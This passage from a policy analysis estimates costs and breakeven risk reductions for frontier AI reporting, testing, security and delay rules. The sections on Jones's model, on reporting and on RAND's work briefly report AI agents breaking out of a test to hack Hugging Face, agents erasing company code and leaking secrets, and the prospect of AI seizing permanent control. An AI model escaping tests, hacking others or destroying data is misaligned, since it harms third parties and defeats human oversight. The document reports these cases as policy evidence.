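The baseline result does not pass a simple breakeven check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 each, using Jones's figure of $85,000 in GDP per person. The spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, a quarter of the cost. The model treats average consumption, $56,000 a year, as a person's whole income. On that figure the spending costs $88,000, which is still more than the benefit.

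The discrepancy seems to come from the units. Removing all the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, and spending one year's GDP removes half of that risk, so a year's GDP buys safety worth about 0.3 years of GDP. Spending for ten years instead of one buys more safety but costs ten times as much, and Jones's rule multiplies only the benefit by the number of years, T. If the rule counts the ten years in both the benefit and the cost, its left side is about 0.3 instead of 3, and the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. The random runs use the same equations, so the 65 percent figure is probably too high.

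Spending money on AI risk may still be worthwhile. Jones recommends spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year. Over ten years this costs $8,500 per person, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk. On Jones's baseline assumptions it would lower the risk by only 0.033 points. But if the initial risk were 5 percent, as in the survey, the same spending would lower it by about 0.17 points, twice the breakeven amount. It would also pay for itself if safety work were three times as productive as Jones assumes, which nobody can rule out.

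Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), where he teaches, that he could not say exactly what the right amount is, only that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That weaker claim may well be true, because when a field has had little money, the first few billion dollars might pay for much more useful work than the model's smooth curve implies. But this would be a judgment about particular projects, which the model does not cover.

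Jones's model is even less useful for judging mandates, because it makes safety depend only on the amount of money spent. A law's effect may have little to do with its cost. A duty to report dangerous behavior might take a developer a few hundred hours a year and lead it to withdraw an AI model that would have caused a disaster, while an expensive testing program might change no decisions. Jones also assumes that companies will develop advanced AI, so his costs do not include the benefits people lose if a rule delays it. He does give a general reason for government to act, which is that AI companies impose risks on everyone else, so their own choices are almost certainly inefficient. He leaves open which policies would correct this, but mentions a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research as one possibility.

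### Shulman and Thornley's package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley instead start with a list of things the US government could buy and ask whether the list passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Longtermists want to make sure that humanity's distant future goes well, and some argue for preventing extinction because it would stop vast numbers of future people from existing. Shulman and Thornley think a democracy could not adopt a policy based on that argument, which would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. So they set out to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing.

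They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord for the probabilities. He puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. His figure for AI combines a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within the century and a 20 percent chance that it then leads to an existential catastrophe. If the three risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17 percent over the century, or 1.85 percent per decade if spread evenly. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion out of 9 billion people would kill five-ninths of Americans, so the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

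Shulman and Thornley estimate that their package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Almost all of that is for biosecurity: vaccines and protective equipment, safer laboratories, and a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. They allow up to $10 billion for research on how to make powerful AI systems do what people intend, how neural networks behave, and what rules and institutions could govern AI. They assume that the whole package would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

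The rest is arithmetic. A reduction of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points, which saves about 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million. At $7 million per life, the lowest of the government values they consider, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then suppose that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7 percent a year, the benefit is:

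$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

So the benefit is about 1.6 times the cost, on assumptions that Shulman and Thornley chose to be unfavorable. On assumptions they consider more realistic, with $11.8 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to people already alive, so the benefits to them alone exceed the package's cost.

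Their numbers also give a breakeven point. Under the unfavorable assumptions, a $400 billion package breaks even if it reduces the decade's total risk by about 0.062 percentage points, or about 3 percent of that risk. For AI alone, $10 billion has to reduce the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or a 1 in 65,000 chance. Ord's estimate of 10 percent per century is about 1 percent per decade, so this reduction is 0.15 percent of the risk from AI. The typical estimate of the skeptics in Rosenberg and Karger's study is about 0.013 percent per decade, so the same $10 billion would have to remove around 12 percent of the risk.

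### Objections to the package

The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is an assumption, and it matters more than anything else in the calculation. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that might be ours, given what we know. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in every 1,000 of them, and call this a low bar. The bar looks higher as a share of the risk, because with a baseline of 1.85 percent, the package has to remove more than 5 percent of the combined risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war. If the baseline were a tenth as large, it would have to remove more than half.

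Ord's 10 percent figure for AI is an estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Shulman and Thornley treat it as the risk that AI kills at least 5 billion people. But AI systems could take permanent control of the world and leave most people alive. The value of a statistical life only covers deaths, so it cannot measure how terrible that would be. If a good part of Ord's 10 percent consists of outcomes like this, the calculation overstates the number of lives that AI safety spending would save and leaves out the harm of permanently losing control to AI.

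Another objection is that the money might save more lives elsewhere. Health economists often judge treatments by the cost of each additional year of healthy life, and American researchers have long used a threshold of $50,000. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 a year, which roughly allows for inflation and economic growth since the 1990s, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000 the benefit would be about $206 billion, so the whole package would fail a cost-benefit test, though they believe many of its parts would still pass. They reply that the old threshold never had much justification and that more principled estimates are higher.

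Part of their case avoids most of these problems. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the yearly probability is about 1 percent. Lowering it to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic part of the package costs less than that and could plausibly achieve the reduction, so it pays for itself even if no engineered virus ever kills billions. No similar argument can be made for AI catastrophes, because there is no record of past ones.

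### RAND's work on smaller disasters and on research

Many AI disasters would be much smaller than the deaths of billions. In *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (RAND, October 2025), Brian Jackson and David Frelinger examined what must be true for different ways of preventing, limiting and responding to AI disasters to be worth their cost. They used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to estimate plausible damage. The scenarios cost anywhere from millions of dollars to billions or more, and all fall well short of a national catastrophe, as Jackson explains in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026).

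Small losses can justify a rule if they happen often enough. If $1 billion accidents happened five times a year, a mandate costing $100 million a year would need to prevent 2 percent of them to break even. Jackson thinks damaging AI incidents may become a normal part of economic life because companies are adding unpredictable AI agents to complex, tightly connected systems where small failures can spread. He mentions agents that have erased a company's code and leaked secrets, and AI-assisted software changes that caused outages.

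Frequent accidents would also be easier to study than a single global catastrophe. After a few years, insurers could estimate how often they happen and what they cost. But it's less clear that a mandate on frontier developers would prevent many of them. Jackson argues that resilience to AI risk depends less on how companies develop models than on how people and organizations deploy them. A bank that gives an agent too much access to its accounts may lose a lot of money even if the developer tested the model carefully. The bank also has reasons to avoid that loss even without a mandate.

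A RAND study published in March 2026 comes closest to the method described here. It uses breakeven analysis to examine whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be worth the money, under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

However, research programs and mandates differ in both their costs and their benefits. Most of the cost of research is in its budget, while a mandate can also delay or discourage AI development, and that loss doesn't appear in any budget. Research makes people safer only if somebody uses it. For example, a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its developers would reduce risk only if developers ran it and acted on the results, which a mandate could require. But a mandate to test for deception would achieve little without a good test. If the test and the mandate are each useless alone but together remove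 a tenth of the risk, separate breakeven calculations could credit that full tenth to each of them, or to neither.

### Where the calculations differ

The table compares the two studies that quantify the whole calculation. Jones's column shows his recommended minimum of 1 percent of GDP, with a life valued at $10 million and no discounting. Shulman and Thornley's column uses their own unfavorable assumptions.

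| | Jones | Shulman and Thornley |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI kills everyone | AI, a pandemic or nuclear war kills at least 5 billion people |
| Baseline risk over ten years | 1% | 1.85% |
| Spending over ten years | about $3 trillion | $400 billion |
| Reduction needed to break even | 0.085 points | 0.062 points |
| Reduction assumed | 0.033 points | 0.1 points |

The baseline risks differ by less than a factor of two, and the losses by a similar factor, but the assumptions about effectiveness differ much more. Shulman and Thornley expect three times the risk reduction for less than a seventh of the money, which makes each dollar more than 20 times as effective as Jones assumes. Some of this gap is reasonable, since most of their money goes to pandemic defenses that engineers already know how to build, while Jones considers only AI. But the figures in both analyses are judgments, and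 different judgments could reverse either result. The two RAND studies handle this better because they present their results as conditional on assumptions that the reader can reject.

None of this work compares a mandate with what companies would do voluntarily, although the benefit of a mandate is only what it adds to those voluntary efforts. In March 2026, RAND listed a cost-benefit analysis that makes this comparison for European rules on screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous pathogen. It compares voluntary, conditional and mandatory screening, and covers the effects on biosecurity, research and the market. An equivalent study for frontier AI would have to estimate how much testing, reporting and security developers would provide without a law, and what the additional precautions required by a law would cost.

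## What do testing, reporting and security rules cost?

Few published figures exist for the cost of frontier AI rules. Officials have estimated the hours that reporting would take, and researchers have estimated the cost of some kinds of testing. Nobody seems to have published a cost for protecting model weights from skilled thieves. The table gives a low and a high yearly compliance cost for each kind of mandate, meaning what developers spend to meet it plus what the government spends to enforce it.

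| Mandate | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | $2 million | $15 million | Official hours and a state budget estimate; one executive's guess |
| Testing | $15 million | $900 million | A 2023 estimate per model; ten times that estimate |
| Security | $50 million | $7.5 billion | Assumed spending on staff and data centers |

For testing and security, the low figures cover five companies and the high figures cover fifteen, the most that the Commerce Department thought were above its reporting thresholds in 2024. The table leaves out indirect costs, which are the benefits people lose when a mandate delays, deters or relocates AI development. A long delay could cost more than all the costs in the table combined.

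### Reporting

The Commerce Department did not convert the 5,000 hours a year in its Federal Register notice into dollars. It planned to collect the reports through an existing program of industry surveys and said the extra hours did not change that program's overall cost estimate. The dollar cost depends on who does the work. Rinehart (2025) gives two hourly rates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. Economists who studied California's privacy rules used $56.40 for a mix of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, while outside cybersecurity consultants charge about $148. At those rates, 5,000 hours would cost between $282,000 and $740,000.

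Companies thought the estimate was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, surveyed its members and told the department that each report would need people from computing, model testing, business forecasting and legal teams. It asked for yearly reports instead of quarterly ones, but offered no estimate of its own. It also misread the department's total of 5,000 hours. Dividing that total among 15 companies gives 333 hours each, which the Chamber took to be the most any company would need. But the department expected at most 15 companies to report, so 333 hours is the lowest possible average. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours.

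Rinehart quotes one industry estimate, that the reports could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. This is weak evidence because it comes from Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company called Pundi X, not a frontier AI company. Still, the higher figure would buy about 5,500 hours from consultants, or nearly three people working full time, which is believable for a developer that has to coordinate several teams. For fifteen companies, it comes to about $12 million a year.

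The government also has to spend money on handling the reports. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported the state Justice Department's estimate that SB 53 would cost it $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterward, for eight staff and outside consultants. That estimate was for the July 2025 draft, which required incident reports to go to the attorney general. Under the final law they go to the Office of Emergency Services, so some of the cost has moved to that agency. Adding $2 million to the lowest and highest figures for companies gives about $2.3 million and $14 million, which the table rounds.

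New York will charge large developers proportional shares of the cost of running the RAISE Act, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The fees shift the cost to developers without changing what society spends, so adding them to the state's budget for the same work would count that cost twice. Fines are also transfers from companies to the state, so they do not belong in C.

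Neither committee of the California legislature that analyzed SB 53's costs estimated what developers would spend. Supporters quoted by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025) said the duties were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. If that is true, the law costs very little because it changes very little. An analyst who leaves out the cost of a safety framework because the company would have written it anyway cannot also credit the law with preventing accidents through that framework.

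### Asking language models to estimate the hours

Official estimates of paperwork have a poor record. According to Rinehart, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of them in 2018 and found that 76 included no dollar cost. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

As an alternative, Rinehart told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and estimate how many hours it would take to comply with each of three rules. These were the Commerce proposal and two of California's privacy rules, one on assessing risks to consumers' privacy and the other on automated decisions. The table shows their first-year estimates in hours per company.

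| Rule | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Commerce reports | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

He concluded that officials probably underestimate compliance costs generally. The estimates for the privacy rules partly support this, especially after the first year. California expected risk assessments to take only 18 to 36 hours a year by then, while the models' estimates ranged from 40 to 240. The results for the Commerce proposal are less clear. ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure, Grok's was 14 percent above it, and only Claude's was much higher. Even Claude's 1,140 hours would fit the department's total if four or five companies had to report instead of fifteen.

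A more basic problem is that nobody compared the models' answers with hours that companies had recorded. The answers may reflect what consultants and law firms write about compliance, and those firms have a reason to make it sound laborious. Agreement among the models would be weak evidence of accuracy, because they were trained on much of the same text. Researchers could easily run a better test by asking the models about older rules for which companies kept good records, then checking whether the models' or the agencies' estimates were closer to the recorded hours.

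Rinehart's ten-year totals also look wrong. California put the average first-year cost of the risk assessments at $207 million for all businesses, followed by $31 million to $62 million a year. Over ten years that adds up to less than $800 million, but Rinehart gives $4.4 billion to $7 billion. His total for automated decisions also seems too high, by a factor of about ten. The privacy rules are expensive mainly because they could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses, while a frontier AI law applies to a handful.

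*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart 2025) later applied the same method to a draft of New York's law. The models estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The upper figures seem to come from *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a document Claude wrote estimating the hours needed for each duty in the draft. It includes 400 to 600 hours for writing safety and security protocols, for example, although the large developers already had their own.

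Lawmakers then amended the bill heavily. Under the final version, a developer can meet its duty to publish a transparency report by putting the information in a system card or model card, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. These cards describe a model and its test results, and the leading developers publish them anyway. Even if fifteen companies each paid consultants for 2,810 hours, the total would be about $6 million, well within the range for reporting.

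### Testing

The published prices for testing are old. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a high-quality set of pre-release tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12 percent of Google's estimated spending on training Gemini. Wilson described this as back-of-the-napkin math, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives its assumptions in more detail. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American laws, it estimates €644,000 for an internal team of two red-teaming specialists and three operations and legal staff working for a little over five months. Outside evaluators cost another €410,000, based on interviews and on prices in other heavily regulated industries. Documentation and quality management cost €360,000, based mostly on the European Commission's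 estimate for other AI systems. The total is €1.4 million per model, or about $1.5 million at the exchange rate of the time.

The Future Society meant this estimate as an upper limit. It used San Francisco salaries, assumed that the model would fail its first outside evaluation, and priced a strict draft by the European Parliament instead of the weaker proposals then under discussion. It counted only work beyond what companies were already doing. It did not price the final AI Act or the Code of Practice, for which no official cost estimate seems to exist. In 2023, academics and nonprofits did most outside evaluations, so there was hardly any market price to observe. Developers do not seem to have published what they pay for testing today.

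The low figure in the table is The Future Society's cost per model, applied to five companies that each release two new models a year. For the high figure, fifteen companies release four models each, and testing costs ten times as much per model. That comes to $60 million a year for each company, enough to employ about 130 researchers at the highest salary in The Future Society's estimate. A strict mandate could plausibly require that many, because some tests measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, such as planning the production of a pathogen, and these need many participants and expert graders. Developers might also have to test models that they only use internally, and pay for evaluators who work inside the company, as Amodei has proposed.

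Wilson and The Future Society both stress that testing costs little compared with building a model. The Future Society puts the cost of testing at 0.07 percent of the investment for a model of this size. The percentage is this low partly because the investment includes the full price of chips that the developer can use again. A small percentage shows that developers can afford the tests, but we can't judge from it whether the tests are worth the money.

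### Security

The cost of protecting model weights depends on who might try to steal them. A developer can keep out most amateur hackers by applying ordinary security measures carefully. Keeping out a major intelligence agency is much harder, since it can bribe employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and spend years looking for a way in. The next table shows what each company might add to its existing security at three levels. The staff numbers and equipment costs are assumptions. Each employee costs about $460,000 a year, the highest salary in The Future Society's estimate.

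| Attacker | Added security | Cost per company per year |
|---|---|---|
| Individual hackers and small gangs | 20 staff | $10 million |
| Well-funded criminal groups | 100 staff and $50 million of equipment | $100 million |
| Leading intelligence agencies | 300 staff and a $1 billion rebuilding of data centers every three years | $500 million |

At the highest level, rebuilding accounts for $354 million of the yearly cost, at a discount rate of 3 percent. The low figure for the industry is for five companies at the cheapest level, and the high figure is for fifteen at the most expensive. A sensible mandate would probably require the highest level only from the few companies whose models are most worth stealing, which would cost $2.5 billion for five companies. The extra spending might still not keep out a determined state.

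The largest developers can afford $500 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate $500 million is less than 1 percent of its annual revenue. But a company that had only just reached the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws would have to spend all of its revenue. A fixed security standard could therefore keep smaller companies out of the frontier even though its total cost looks modest for the industry.

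Company filings may eventually provide better figures than these. Anthropic warned investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public share sale, that its position on AI safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action", as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. This warning concerns how governments might treat the company, and an analyst cannot use it to estimate compliance costs.

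### Will AI make compliance cheap?

All of these estimates are based on the cost of human labor, but AI may soon do much of the work. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI agents will be able to run many safety tests, watch for incidents, write transparency reports, answer regulators' questions and train employees. They say they usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that forecasts that ignore this automation will overstate compliance costs. Some developers already use AI models to look for flaws in other models, and compliance staff in many industries report that AI tools help them.

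Compliance costs can fall faster than regulators expect. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's rule on power plant emissions. Complying turned out to be much cheaper than first estimated, largely because the price of renewable energy kept falling.

AI agents cannot make every part of compliance cheap. Software cannot guard a data center or replace insecure hardware. Some tests need people, either because the test measures what a person can do with the model's help or because the rule requires human judgment. And if a law requires developers to wait six months before distributing a model's weights, better software cannot shorten the wait.

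By their argument, the reporting cost estimated here would fall to roughly what the government spends on reading the reports, and AI could do some of that reading too. Much of the testing would also get cheaper, but most of the $354 million a year for rebuilding at the highest level of security would remain. Lower prices do not always reduce spending, however. If the price of a test falls from $1 million to $10,000, a regulator may ask for a hundred times as many tests, and that could be a good use of the money.

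Cheaper reports may also be worth less. When employees write a report, somebody in the company has to find out whether it is true. If a model writes it overnight and nobody reads it closely, the company may learn nothing. An analyst who uses the lower cost should therefore re-estimate how much risk the report removes.

### Deterred companies and cautious releases

Some of the largest costs of a rule may come from products that never appear, and compliance budgets don't include those losses. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, led about a third of the apps in Google's Play Store to leave. Consumer surplus in the app market, meaning what users gain beyond what they pay, also fell by about a third.

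Frontier AI laws are unlikely to have an effect that large, because the heavier duties in California and New York apply only to large developers, whereas many app makers are tiny. Wilson argues that the cost of training already keeps most companies out, so a few hundred thousand dollars of testing makes no difference. The argument is persuasive for reporting and ordinary testing, but much less so for the strictest security rules. A company might also hold its revenue or training runs just below a threshold, and its users would lose some of what it could have offered.

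Unpredictable government action can have a similar effect without any mandate. During a standoff between Anthropic and the Trump administration in June 2026, the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that regulating by sudden intervention has a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. A clear mandate could reduce this effect if it replaced sudden interventions with known rules. If the interventions continued, companies would face them in addition to the mandate.

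### How delay can outweigh the paperwork

Waiting for required work to be finished can cost far more than the work itself, as environmental reviews show. According to a 2014 government audit cited by O'Keefe and Frazier, an environmental impact statement for a federal project costs between $250,000 and $2 million. The average statement took 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years. Losing several years' use of a major bridge or power line will usually cost far more than writing the document.

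For AI, suppose that a new generation of models would add $500 billion a year in value compared with the previous generation, or about 1.6 percent of US output. This number is purely illustrative. If a rule delays the new models by 75 days, the middle of the 60-to-90-day range in Amodei's outline, the loss is:

$500 billion × 75 / 365 ≈ $103 billion

That is about twelve times the combined yearly cost of reporting, testing and security, using the highest estimate for each. Each day of delay costs $1.4 billion, so if a testing mandate delayed the models by one day, the lost value would exceed the cost of a year of testing.

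The timing of a test can therefore matter much more than its price. The Future Society's internal evaluation takes a little over five months and costs €644,000. If the team works while the developer is still training the model, there may be no other cost. If the release has to wait until the team finishes, the delay costs about $220 billion in this example. Doubling the team to halve the time would leave the wage bill unchanged and cut the cost of the delay by $110 billion.

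The cost of delay would be smaller if the new generation added less than $500 billion a year, and that figure may be far too high. It is more than seven times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Users often gain more than they pay, so the value could exceed revenue, but if the new generation added only $50 billion a year, a 75-day delay would cost $10 billion. The cost would also be smaller if developers would have waited anyway. If a company would have spent 45 of the 75 days on its own safety work, the mandate would add only 30 days, and the original $103 billion would fall to $41 billion.

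Slow adoption can also reduce the loss from a 75-day delay. Suppose use of the new models would grow steadily from nothing to its full level over a year. The value in the first 75 days would then be only about $11 billion, and customers would lose only that amount if they prepared during the wait and caught up as soon as the models arrived. If they start preparing only when the models arrive, every later stage of adoption also comes 75 days late, and the loss stays close to $100 billion.

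A rule's cost also depends on what it delays. Delaying one company's model costs society little if customers can get a nearly equivalent one from a competitor, even though the company loses sales. The cost of Amodei's waiting period would come from delaying later generations of models, since it would not by itself keep a finished model from customers. Gould and Bostock's forecast suggests that these delays could accumulate.

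The cost would be larger if new models speed up medical research, because delaying them would also cause deaths. The analyst should value those lives in the same way as lives lost in a catastrophe. For example, a 75-day delay to treatments that would save 10,000 people a year would mean about 2,050 more deaths, or about $20 billion at $10 million per life. The analyst should add this amount only if the estimate of the models' value does not already include it.

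If the lower value of $50 billion is used and customers catch up at once, the loss falls to about $1 billion, so a reasonable range for one 75-day delay is $1 billion to $100 billion. That is also the yearly cost if a new generation arrives every year and each comes 75 days later than it would have without the rule. If a new generation arrives every two years, the yearly cost is half as much.

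## How much would each kind of rule have to reduce the risk?

The cost estimates span wide ranges, but one round number for each rule is enough to show roughly where the thresholds lie. This section uses $10 million a year for a reporting rule, $200 million for a testing rule, $2 billion for a security rule, and $100 billion for each wait of 60 to 90 days before a stronger model can help build the next one. The first three figures fall within the ranges estimated earlier, and the $100 billion is the top of its range, assuming one wait a year.

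Dividing each cost by each of the four losses gives the breakeven risk reduction per year. "Impossible" means the rule costs more than the catastrophe would.

| Mandate | C | $1 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $3.4 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | $10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 340 million |
| Testing | $200 million | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 17 million |
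| Security | $2 billion | impossible | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Wait | $100 billion | impossible | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 34,000 |

Readers who prefer a different cost estimate can scale the required risk reduction in proportion. For a security rule, the highest estimate, $7.5 billion, would require almost four times the reduction in the table, and the lowest, $50 million, would require a fortieth of it. If *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* is right that compliance will get cheaper, the thresholds for reporting and testing will fall over the next few years, but the threshold for the wait will hardly change.

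The next table converts these reductions into breakeven shares. "Impossible" now means more than 100 percent.

| Loss | Mandate | Baseline 0.01% a year | Baseline 0.1% a year | Baseline 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Reporting | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| | Testing | impossible | 20% | 2% |
| | Security | impossible | impossible | 20% |
| | Wait | impossible | impossible | impossible |
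| $10 trillion | Reporting | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| | Testing | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| | Security | impossible | 20% | 2% |
| | Wait | impossible | impossible | 100% |
| $3.4 quadrillion | Reporting | 0.003% | 0.0003% | 0.00003% |
| | Testing | 0.06% | 0.006% | 0.0006% |
| | Security | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| | Wait | 29% | 3% | 0.3% |

The table leaves out the $1 billion loss because only the reporting rule can break even on it at these baselines. Even that requires the incident to have a 1 percent chance each year and the rule to prevent it every time. Incidents of that size might become common, though, and then it makes more sense to count how many a rule prevents. To break even, a testing rule would have to prevent one every five years, a security rule two every year, and the wait a hundred every year.

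### How much depends on the size of the loss

Reporting costs so little that it would only have to reduce the risk of any very large loss slightly to break even. The wait costs $100 billion, so it can pay for itself only if the catastrophe is close to extinction, or if a catastrophe that kills a million people is at least 1 percent likely each year. Testing and security fall in between, and whether they break even depends on how large and how likely the reader thinks the catastrophe is.

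The assumed loss affects the thresholds more than any of the cost estimates do. Raising it from $1 trillion to $3.4 quadrillion divides every threshold by 3,400, while the cost estimates for security, which have the widest range of the four, vary by a factor of 150. But larger catastrophes are probably rarer, so the larger losses in the table should usually be paired with lower baseline probabilities. If a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 1 percent chance each year and a $10 trillion catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance, the security rule would have to reduce the risk by 20 percent to break even in either case.

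The worried group and the skeptics in the study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues would need very different reductions in risk to justify the same rule. Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone in the country. To break even, the security rule has to remove about 0.02 percent of the risk on the worried group's estimate of about 0.3 percent a year, and about 4.5 percent on the skeptics' estimate of 0.0013 percent. Both groups might accept that it could. The wait has to remove about 1 percent of the risk on the worried group's estimate, but on the skeptics' estimate, removing all of the risk would be worth only about $44 billion, less than half of what the wait costs. The two groups could therefore agree on most of the rules and still have a reason to disagree about the wait.

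### Reporting: four steps before anything is safer

A reporting rule has to remove 1 percent of the risk to break even against a $1 trillion catastrophe with a baseline of 0.1 percent a year. That sounds easy, but four things have to happen first. The company has to report the warning sign, an official has to read the report and see what it means, someone with the power to act has to decide to use it, and the action has to come in time. The share of the risk that the rule removes is the product of four probabilities, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

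share removed = P(report) × P(reader) × P(decision) × P(action in time)

The probabilities apply only to catastrophes that would have happened without the rule, which excludes problems the company would have fixed anyway. If each step happens half the time, the rule removes about 6 percent of the risk, well above the 1 percent required to break even, but if each step happens one time in ten, it removes only 0.01 percent.

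The calculation also works backward. If a rule has to remove a share s of the risk through n steps that are equally likely to succeed, each step must succeed with probability s^(1/n).

| Share the rule must remove | Two steps | Four steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 18% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 32% | 46% |
| 10% | 32% | 56% | 68% |
| 20% | 45% | 67% | 76% |

If a rule depends on four equally reliable steps, each must work about a third of the time for the rule to reduce the risk by 1 percent. A single weak step can keep a rule below that threshold. If officials act on only one report in 200, for example, the rule falls short even if the other three steps always work.

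A hack in 2026 showed how the reporting step can fail. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. A late amendment to the bill had limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm (California Legislature, 2025, *Senate Third Reading SB 53*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack became public anyway, so the gap in the law may have done little damage this time, but the public might not have learned of a less visible escape.

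A company may fail to produce a report even when a law clearly requires it. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. This is an accusation, not a finding by the state. If it is correct, the missing assessments include those for the kind of danger that could cause the largest losses.

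Someone in government then has to read what companies submit. California expects its Office of Emergency Services to spend in the low millions of dollars a year on handling incident reports and summaries of companies' internal risk assessments, which might pay for ten or twenty people. *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes how to sort incident reports as one of the design choices the state still has to make. The risk assessment summaries are also confidential, as the reports to the Commerce Department would have been. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and details that attackers could use, but it also prevents outside experts from catching what a busy official misses.

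The decision may be the weakest step, because California can fine a developer that breaks SB 53 but the law does not let the state hold back a dangerous model. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policies. On that view, the risk might not fall until a different law passes, years after the reports that justified it. Such reporting does more to prevent catastrophes in the 2030s than in 2027, so an analyst who expects the danger soon should give it less credit.

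A rule that works in every other way can also fail because information arrives too late. Under the Commerce Department's quarterly schedule in the Federal Register, a company that discovered a dangerous ability the day after it sent its answers could have waited about three months to report it. If the next answers were incomplete or unclear, the department could have asked for a correction within 14 days and a clarification within seven, adding another three weeks. California's deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours are much shorter, but they apply only to events that count as incidents.

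A reporting rule can also reduce risk even if no official reads the reports. A company that has to publish its risk assessments may test more carefully because customers, journalists and its own staff will see the results. In a letter that the California Legislature quotes, Anthropic supported SB 53 and argued that without such a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety programs to compete. If the law prevented even a small part of these cutbacks, it could meet a 1 percent threshold without any action by the state. When two independent routes remove shares a and b of the risk, together they remove 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so routes that remove 6 percent and 5 percent separately would remove about 10.7 percent together.

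When a rule is justified by a small reduction in risk, a small increase in risk can cancel its benefit. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups warned that spies or criminals might steal the risk summaries from the state. If a reporting rule reduces the risk by 1 percent and stolen summaries increase it by 1 percent, the rule costs $10 million and leaves the risk unchanged.

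### Testing: what happens after a bad result

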